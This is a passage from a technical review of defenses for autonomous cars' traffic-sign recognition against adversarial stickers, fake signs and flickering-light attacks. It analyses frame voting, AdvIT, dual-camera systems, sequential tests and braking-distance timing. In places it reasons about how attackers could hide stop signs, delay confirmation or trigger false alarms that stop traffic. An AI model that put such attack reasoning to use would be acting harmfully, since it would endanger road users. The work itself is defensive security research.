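One divided by the sign's width in pixels falls in a straight line, by v / (f × L) every second, where v is the car's speed, f is the camera's focal length in pixels and L is the sign's real width. The car knows v and f, so it can calculate L from the slope. In the earlier examples, a stop sign grows from 100 to 200 pixels as the car drives from 20 m to 10 m away, which takes 0.89 seconds at 25 mph. The slope gives a width of 76 cm, which is correct. A small sign in a printed advertisement would come out too small and a large restaurant logo too big, but a fake sign of the regulation size would pass.

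Checks on the sign's appearance can help where motion does not. Man and colleagues mention a method by Gürel and colleagues that tests whether a sign's color, text and shape fit together. An octagon labeled as a speed limit would fail this test. A strip of tape that turns 35 into 85, as in McAfee's test, leaves the color and shape of a valid speed limit sign, so only the text could reveal the attack.

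A hiding attack leaves PercepGuard with nothing to check, because an object that the detector never finds has no boxes and no track.

### What to do with an alarm

A detector that catches nearly every attack can still raise mostly false alarms, because nearly all signs are genuine. PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of unaltered objects in BDD100K. Suppose a sign detector has the same false alarm rate and catches 99% of attacks, and that one sign in 10,000 is under attack. Of a million signs, it would flag 99 attacked ones and about 50,000 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

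A car that ignored every flagged sign would miss many genuine ones flagged by mistake. An attacker could also hide a real sign from it with any sticker suspicious enough to trigger the detector. Man and colleagues recommend sending the alarm to the planning software as a warning, without an instruction to ignore the object. The car could then slow down, consult a map or alert the driver.

### Comparing a frame with a prediction from earlier ones

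*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses earlier frames to predict what the current frame should look like. It estimates the optical flow, meaning how far each part of the scene has moved since an earlier frame, and shifts that frame's pixels accordingly. The result is called a pseudo-frame. A neural network analyzes both the pseudo-frame and the current frame, and AdvIT flags the current frame if the outputs differ too much.

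Warping an earlier frame can expose an attacker who edits the video and calculates a separate perturbation for each frame. Each perturbation is a fine pattern fitted to one image, and warping disrupts it. AdvIT detected more than 95% of adversarial frames across tasks that included object detection and human pose estimation.

For object detection, using more earlier frames helped against stronger attacks. Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of earlier frames and the size of the perturbation in this task, and they report the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for a perfect attack detector and 50% for guessing. With one earlier frame, the area fell from 98.3% to 83.5% as the maximum perturbation rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. With five earlier frames, it fell only from 99.9% to 95.2%.

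They also tried an adaptive attack, optimizing the perturbation to fool the network on both the current frame and the pseudo-frames. They added random noise to the optical flow to make this harder, and the attacker averaged over 30 noise samples at each step. The detection rate barely changed. But in their formula the attacker changes only the current frame and can affect the pseudo-frames only by distorting the flow estimate, whereas a sticker on a sign is present in the earlier frames too.

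When a sign has a sticker on it, AdvIT moves the sticker along with the sign as it warps an earlier frame. The pseudo-frame then contains the same altered sign as the current frame, and the network will probably misread both. Man and colleagues similarly object that a patch designed to work across many images can keep the flow consistent from frame to frame. AdvIT seems better suited to an effect that changes between frames, such as colored stripes from a flickering lamp, though GhostStripe's timing control would make those harder to catch.

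AdvIT's check for object detection also ignores labels. For each box in the pseudo-frame, it finds the box in the current frame that overlaps it most, then averages these overlaps. If a stop sign's box stays the same but its label changes from "stop" to "speed limit 45", the score doesn't change. A version for traffic signs would also have to compare labels, and even then it would miss a sticker that produces the same wrong label in every frame.

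### Two cameras and a short vote

A second camera adds information that is not just a repeat of the previous frame. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a camera with a 50° field of view and one with a 25° field of view, which shows distant signs larger. The system has four steps:

1. It reduces the image to 32 brightness levels per color and smooths it, to remove fine perturbations.
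2. It divides the network's output scores by 3 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.
3. It calculates the average entropy, or uncertainty, of each camera's detections and keeps the results of the less uncertain camera.
4. It takes a vote on each object's label over five to seven frames, giving more weight to sharp, high-contrast frames with confident detections.

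The entropy step chooses between cameras and doesn't flag tampering, although Joshi and colleagues call it anomaly detection. The output is a corrected label, so the defense has the same weakness as other votes on labels. If a sticker produces a high-confidence wrong label in one camera and a low-confidence correct label in the other, the entropy step favors the wrong one. The step also chooses one camera for the whole image, so uncertainty about other objects can determine which camera's label for the sign is kept.

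The test used clips of traffic signs and traffic lights with digital attacks and simulated rain, glare and dirt. The error rate, which Joshi and colleagues call the attack success rate, fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. It counts every object that the system missed, misread or located poorly, including errors that would have happened without an attack.

Voting accounts for a little over a quarter of this gain. In an earlier version with the same title, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) added the components one at a time. The rate had fallen to 23.6% before they added voting, which lowered it to 18.2%. In the 2026 version, extending the voting window from seven frames to 30 only lowered the rate from 18.2% to 17.6%.

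The reported clip lengths make it hard to judge how the vote handles lasting disturbances. In the 2026 version, each clip lasts one second, but the simulated disturbances last two to five seconds, so most clips can't show the system recovering after a disturbance ends. The 2025 version gives the same main results but describes clips of at least 15 seconds.

Joshi and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. One calculated perturbations with the defense included and raised the error rate with the defense on from 18.2% to 26.4%. The other optimized a single pattern across seven-frame windows, to match the vote, and reached 23.7%. Without the defense, the attacks reached 42.1% and 39.8%, so the defense still prevented a good part of the errors. The paper's conclusion gives 18.2% for adaptive attacks, which contradicts these results.

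All of the adversarial attacks were digital. The team also photographed printed signs in 15 physical scenarios that reproduced rain, glare, dirt and partial covering. None of these scenarios used an adversarial sticker or a camera in a car moving toward the sign.

As a possible next step, Joshi and colleagues propose that if a stop sign's label changes more than three times in 15 frames, or its confidence is below 0.8, the car should treat it as a stop sign and halt. This rule would help against attacks that make a stop sign flicker between labels. It would also make appearing attacks easier, because a poor fake that the system only sometimes reads as a stop sign could still stop the car.

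### A false sign that never flickers

Suppose someone replaces a 25 mph sign with a 45 mph sign of the regulation size, printed on the same reflective material as a real one. The classifier reads "45" in every frame, even when the image is brightened, and a second camera gives the same result. The sign moves across the image as a roadside sign should, and the frame predicted from earlier ones matches the real frame. None of the detectors' checks would reveal that the sign is false.

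Bayes' rule shows what agreement between frames can tell the car:

odds that the sign is false, given agreement = odds beforehand × P(agreement | false) / P(agreement | genuine)

Suppose one sign in 10,000 is false, and readings of a genuine sign agree across frames on 95% of approaches. If readings of a crude sticker agree on only 19% of approaches, agreement multiplies the odds that the sign is false by 19/95, or 0.2, which lowers them to about one in 50,000. If readings of the false sign also agree on 95% of approaches, agreement leaves the odds at one in 10,000. The odds are the same with five frames or 500, as long as extra frames affect false and genuine signs equally.

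Agreement between frames measures how stable a reading is, but a stable reading can still be false. A genuine sign can also produce unstable readings, for example when a branch covers part of it. If an attacker improves a sticker until it works at every distance, the sticker becomes harder to distinguish from a genuine sign with these checks.

Views from other vehicles have the same limitation. A car on a side road may see the sign from an angle at which a sticker attack fails, but it would read the false 45 mph sign as clearly as other cars do.

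Pictures from earlier dates are more useful, because the attacker can't change what the sign looked like last year. Suppose a car company has images of the same spot from ten drives, nine of them from before the swap. A vote across the ten would give 25 mph and expose the false sign. But if the road authority had raised the limit to 45 mph last week, the same vote would reject a genuine sign. To tell the two cases apart, the car needs the authority's record of which limit applies.

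## What waiting for agreement costs in time and distance

The argument's last premise is that the car has time to wait. A combination rule can produce the right answer and still fail if the answer comes after the car should have begun to brake.

### From frames to meters

If a rule needs k frames and the software processes f frames a second, confirmation takes k/f seconds. A car moving at v meters per second travels v × k / f meters in that time. At 30 frames a second, a car going 30 mph (13.4 m/s) travels 2.7 m in six frames and 13.4 m in 30 frames. At 130 km/h, it travels 36 m in 30 frames. The delay is one frame interval shorter if measured from the first frame, which matters only at low frame rates.

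Here f is the detector's frame rate, which can be much lower than the camera's. The $399 computer that Mishra and colleagues tested ran its detector about five times a second. At that rate, six frames take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 16 m.

The car also needs room to stop. With a constant deceleration a, the braking distance is v² / 2a. Wang and colleagues used 3.4 m/s² for gentle braking and 6 m/s² for hard braking in their driving simulation, which gives these distances:

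| Speed | Hard braking | Gentle braking | Waiting 6 frames | Waiting 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 2.2 m | 11 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 2.7 m | 13 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 3.1 m | 16 m |
| 130 km/h | 109 m | 192 m | 7.2 m | 36 m |

The waiting distance grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 25 mph, a car therefore travels slightly farther during a 30-frame wait than during a hard stop, while at 130 km/h it travels only a third of the hard-braking distance during the wait.

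### The latest point for confirming a stop sign

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), which deals with detecting people in a vehicle's path, divides the total delay into time for perception and time for the response. If the response takes T seconds, a car has to confirm a stop sign no later than

v² / 2a + v × T

meters before the stop line. It has to detect the sign earlier still, by another v × k / f meters. If the first detection comes at distance D, the largest number of frames the car can wait for is

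k = f × (D − v² / 2a − v × T) / v

Suppose a car is moving at 30 mph when its detector first sees a stop sign 20 m away, and the stop line is level with the sign. Hard braking takes 15 m, which leaves 5 m to wait for agreement between frames. If the response takes no time, that is 11 frames at 30 frames a second. Each tenth of a second of response time removes three of those frames.

| Frames waited | Distance left | Deceleration needed | Speed at the line with hard braking |
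|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | 4.5 m/s² | Stops |
| 6 | 17.3 m | 5.2 m/s² | Stops |
| 11 | 15.1 m | 6.0 m/s² | Just stops |
| 15 | 13.3 m | 6.8 m/s² | 10 mph |
| 30 | 6.6 m | 13.6 m/s² | 22 mph |

A gentle stop is impossible here under any rule, because it takes 26 m.

YOLO v2, one of the detectors in the simulation by Wang and colleagues, has about this range. It detected a clean stop sign in 31% of frames at 15–20 m and in none at 20–25 m. If frames are independent, a car that accepts a sign on first detection would confirm it within the 11 frames on 98% of approaches, while a car that needs six detections in a row would do so on 0.4%.

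Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, used a similar calculation in a model of how many frames a self-driving car must process to avoid collisions. They assume braking at no less than 4.9 m/s² and keep a tenth of the available distance in reserve. By those standards, a stop sign first seen at 20 m is already too close at 30 mph, because braking takes 18.4 m and only 18 m is available after the reserve is subtracted.

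Their model calculates the confirmation delay as K × (l − l₀), where K is 5 frames, l is the longest safe processing time per frame, and l₀ is the current processing time. The result is zero when l equals l₀, so the formula seems to count only the extra delay from slower processing. At 33 milliseconds per frame, waiting five frames would add 2.2 m of travel for a car going 30 mph.

### Attacks that only cause a delay

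The formula for k assumes that the detector finds the sign in every frame after the first. If it finds the sign in a share p of frames, independently, the average wait for k detections in a row is

(1 − p^k) / (p^k × (1 − p))

frames. For six in a row, this is 9 frames at p = 0.9 and 25 frames at p = 0.7. At 30 mph, 25 frames cost 11 m.

If a rule resets its count after every missed detection, an attacker can delay or prevent confirmation without hiding the sign for long. Suppose an attack hides the stop sign in 30% of frames. In the 20 m example, the car would get six detections in a row within its 11 frames on only 29% of approaches, and would confirm the sign too late or never on the rest. A rule that needs three detections in five frames would confirm the sign in time on at least 97% of approaches.

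An attack can be much stronger at distances where the car still has room to stop. When Wang and colleagues fitted the RP2 pattern to the braking point, its average success rate between the braking distance and the detector's maximum range rose from 33% to 85%.

Cars that only display signs need even more distance, because the driver has to notice the display and react. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the car covers another 20 m at 30 mph and has to display the stop sign at least 35 m before reaching it.

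### Signs that can wait

A new speed limit takes effect at the sign, and the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed it only as they passed the sign. A car that waits until then can use every frame of the approach. On a 50 m approach at 30 mph, that is 112 frames, compared with 78 for a stop sign if the car brakes hard and 53 if it brakes gently.

If the software controls the car's speed and waits until the sign to start braking, the car exceeds the new limit only briefly. Slowing from 50 to 30 mph at 3.4 m/s² takes 2.6 seconds and 47 m. The software can wait to respond to a higher limit without any risk.

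| Error | Stop sign | Lower speed limit | Higher speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign accepted late | Hard braking, or crossing the line at speed | A few seconds of speeding | A few seconds of slow driving |
| Real sign missed | Driving into a junction without stopping | Speeding until the next sign | Slow driving until the next sign |
| False sign accepted | An unexpected stop in traffic | Unexpected slowing | Speeding until the next sign |

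This suggests different rules for different signs. A car could accept a stop sign after a few detections but require agreement over most of the approach before speeding up.

Results from Kaur and colleagues fit such a division. With their classifier for American signs, the tamper detector was as accurate on attacked stop signs with a ten-frame vote as with a 30-frame vote. On clean 35 mph signs, its accuracy rose from 87.4% with ten frames to 95.8% with 30. The longer vote helped on the sign type where a longer wait is acceptable, though with five or so videos per sign this may be chance.

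Giving more weight to near frames, as Kaur and colleagues suggest, also works better for speed limits than for stop signs, because the nearest frames of a stop sign arrive after the last point at which the car could brake in time. In the earlier ten-frame record, the weighted sum defeated both the hiding attack and the fake sign. If the last three frames fall within the braking distance, the car has to decide after frame 7, when the real sign has 7 of 28 points and the fake one has 21. The weighted sum then misses the real sign and accepts the fake one.

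### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed window makes the car wait as long for an obvious sign as for a doubtful one. *Seeing into Darkness* (2016), a study of recognizing images in very low light, argues that the length of observation should depend on how serious errors and delays are and how difficult the task is. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) likewise includes a penalty that rises with time. For a stop sign, that penalty is small until the latest confirmation point and then jumps.

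The classic method for deciding early is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each frame, the car updates a running total:

λ = Σ ln[ P(r_t | real) / P(r_t | false) ]

Here r_t is the reading in frame t, and the two probabilities are the chances of getting that reading from a real sign and from a false one. α is the tolerated chance of accepting a false sign, and β is the tolerated chance of rejecting a real one. The car accepts the sign when λ reaches ln[(1 − β) / α], rejects it when λ falls to ln[β / (1 − α)], and otherwise takes another frame.

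Suppose the system reads "stop" in 90% of frames of a real stop sign and in 30% of frames of a false one, and α and β are both 1%. The thresholds are then 4.6 and −4.6. Each "stop" reading adds ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10, and any other reading adds ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95.

- Five "stop" readings in a row bring the total to 5.5, and the car accepts the sign.
- With one miss along the way, it needs seven frames. With two misses, it needs ten.
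- Three misses in a row bring the total to −5.8, and the car rejects the sign.

If frames are independent, the sequential test takes about 6.5 frames on average for a real sign and five for a false one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 12 frames. The 20 m example allows only 11, so the fixed-length test finishes one frame too late, while the sequential test accepts the real sign in time on 94% of approaches. According to *Seeing into Darkness*, no other method can respond faster at the same accuracy for simple two-way choices.

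The example depends on knowing the two reading rates, and an attacker can change them. If a hiding attack lowers the rate for a real sign from 90% to below 64%, the total drifts toward rejection, even if the car still reads the sign correctly in most frames.

It also depends on the frames being statistically independent. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, call that assumption too crude for data such as video. They note that Wald needed it only to guarantee that the test ends and to make the total easy to calculate. The limits on the error rates still hold without it, as long as the total uses the true joint probability of all the frames.

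In the copying model from the discussion of voting, a correlation of 0.5 means that all frames copy one reading on half of all approaches. A car that combines the frames as if they were independent would then accept a false sign on about 15% of approaches instead of 1%. If the car uses the correct joint probabilities, an unbroken series of "stop" readings multiplies the odds that the sign is real by five at most. The threshold requires a factor of 99, so the test never reaches a decision and meets its target error rate only for that reason.

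Ebihara and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the total evidence while allowing each frame to depend on a chosen number of earlier ones. The method adds up the evidence from overlapping groups of frames and subtracts the part neighboring groups share. On three video databases, none of which contained traffic signs, it was more accurate than other classifiers while using fewer frames.

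### Uncertainty estimates over a series of signs

Groß and colleagues developed an alternative specifically for traffic signs. Their software takes a majority vote and estimates how likely the result is to be wrong. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, bases the estimate on image conditions such as rain and on four features of the series so far:

- the share of frames that agree with the current result
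- the number of frames
- the number of different labels
- the summed certainty of the frames that agree.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The new method's estimates scored 0.036, compared with 0.049 for multiplying the uncertainties of single frames and 0.059 for using the highest of them. The first and last features alone were enough for the best result.

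In 66% of cases, the method could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. A car could accept a sign early in those cases and keep looking in the others. It would still need at least three frames to gain anything from the vote, because when two frames disagree, the vote uses the later one's result.

These guarantees apply to ordinary disturbances such as rain and dirt. Groß and colleagues did not test attacks, and if a sticker produced the same wrong label in every frame, the software would probably report low uncertainty.

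### Slowing down before the car is sure

A car can also gain time by braking gently before it confirms the sign. In the 20 m example, a car that slows at 3.4 m/s² from first detection and at 6 m/s² after confirmation can wait for 29 frames instead of 11 and still stop at the line.

If a sign is false, the car loses more speed the longer it takes to reject the sign. After five frames, the car has lost a little over 1 mph. After 29 frames, it has slowed from 30 to about 22 mph, which may surprise the driver behind but is much less disruptive than a full stop.

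*Fast sequential forensic camera identification* (2015) uses a similar two-stage design to check whether a photo came from a particular camera. A quick sequential test examines small groups of pixels, with thresholds set so that it rarely misses a match. If it finds one, a second test uses the whole image and removes most of the false matches. In a car, the first stage would start gentle braking and the second would determine whether the car stops.

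### Computing time

Kaur and colleagues measured 7 to 11 microseconds for the vote. A car at 30 mph moves less than a fifth of a millimeter in that time. Analyzing the images takes longer. The slowest of the three tamper detectors they compared needed 0.049 seconds per image, so it could check only about two of every three frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera. These times exclude the tracker.

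Atif and colleagues measured much longer times, using MATLAB on a laptop processor with a graphics card. Their fastest two-frame system took 0.40 seconds to process a new frame, while the same classifier took 0.20 seconds on single frames. With a larger network, the two-frame system took 1.61 seconds and the single-frame classifier took 1.42. In both cases, a second classifier, which combines the outputs, took about 0.2 seconds. The system stores its outputs for older frames, so a longer window adds little computation.

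They consider this fast enough because they believe cars rarely sample more than one frame a second for sign recognition. At 30 mph and one frame a second, the car travels 13 m between the first frame and the second. It travels another 22 m while the slower system processes the second frame, and a hard stop takes 15 m. The car would therefore have to detect a stop sign 50 m ahead to stop in time. Faster hardware would reduce only the 22 m travelled during processing.

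A car with many cameras can also shift computing power to the one that needs it. In simulated traffic, Hsiao and colleagues found that their system could avoid collisions while processing 36% or less of the frames that a standard 30-frame-per-second system handles. A car could use some of the freed computing power to run the detector more often on an unconfirmed sign. It would then collect a given number of frames sooner, but those frames would be closer together in time and more alike.

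### When the frames never agree

Some signs will still be unresolved at the latest confirmation point. The forensic camera test limits the number of observations and switches to a test on the whole image if the result is still inconclusive at that limit. For a car, the limit is a distance, and it comes sooner at higher speeds.

How the car should respond at that point depends on which labels are in dispute. If the readings alternate between a 25 and a 45 mph limit, it can keep to the lower one until it finds other evidence, such as a map. If they alternate between "stop" and a speed limit, the car should prepare to stop, because continuing at full speed risks a collision at the junction.

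Hsiao and colleagues list three responses for a car whose processing is too slow to be safe: switch to an emergency backup system, shut down nonessential functions such as entertainment, or process more frames from the affected camera. The last two help only if the car has too few frames. If a sticker is causing the disagreement, more frames from the same camera will probably produce the same disagreement.

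Handing control to the driver takes time too. At 30 mph, the car has to alert the driver 35 m before the stop line to allow 1.5 seconds for reaction and 15 m for hard braking. If it first detects the sign at 50 m, it has 33 frames in which to conclude that it can't identify the sign. A driver who is not watching the road would need an earlier warning.

Any such response gives an attacker a new and easier goal. Suppose the car slows or alerts the driver if at least four of 15 readings differ from the majority. With a genuine sign and independent errors in 5% of frames, this happens on about 0.5% of approaches. An attack that causes the same wrong label in 30% of frames fails to change the majority vote on 95% of approaches, but it produces at least four wrong readings on 70% of them. To trigger the response, the attack doesn't have to work from most positions or keep one label stable. The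 flickering light without timing control, which failed against a vote because its labels kept changing, would be well suited to triggering it.

The damage depends on how strongly the car reacts. If it brakes to a halt whenever labels conflict, an attacker can stop traffic with a pattern too weak to pass for a stop sign. Under the gentle braking described above, the same pattern slows each car by a few miles an hour, and the car can speed up again as soon as it rejects the sign. The damage from handovers is harder to limit because the attacker can trigger one in every passing car, and drivers who get repeated false alarms may stop responding to them.

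Ignoring unresolved signs would be no safer, because an attacker could then hide a stop sign just by making its readings disagree.
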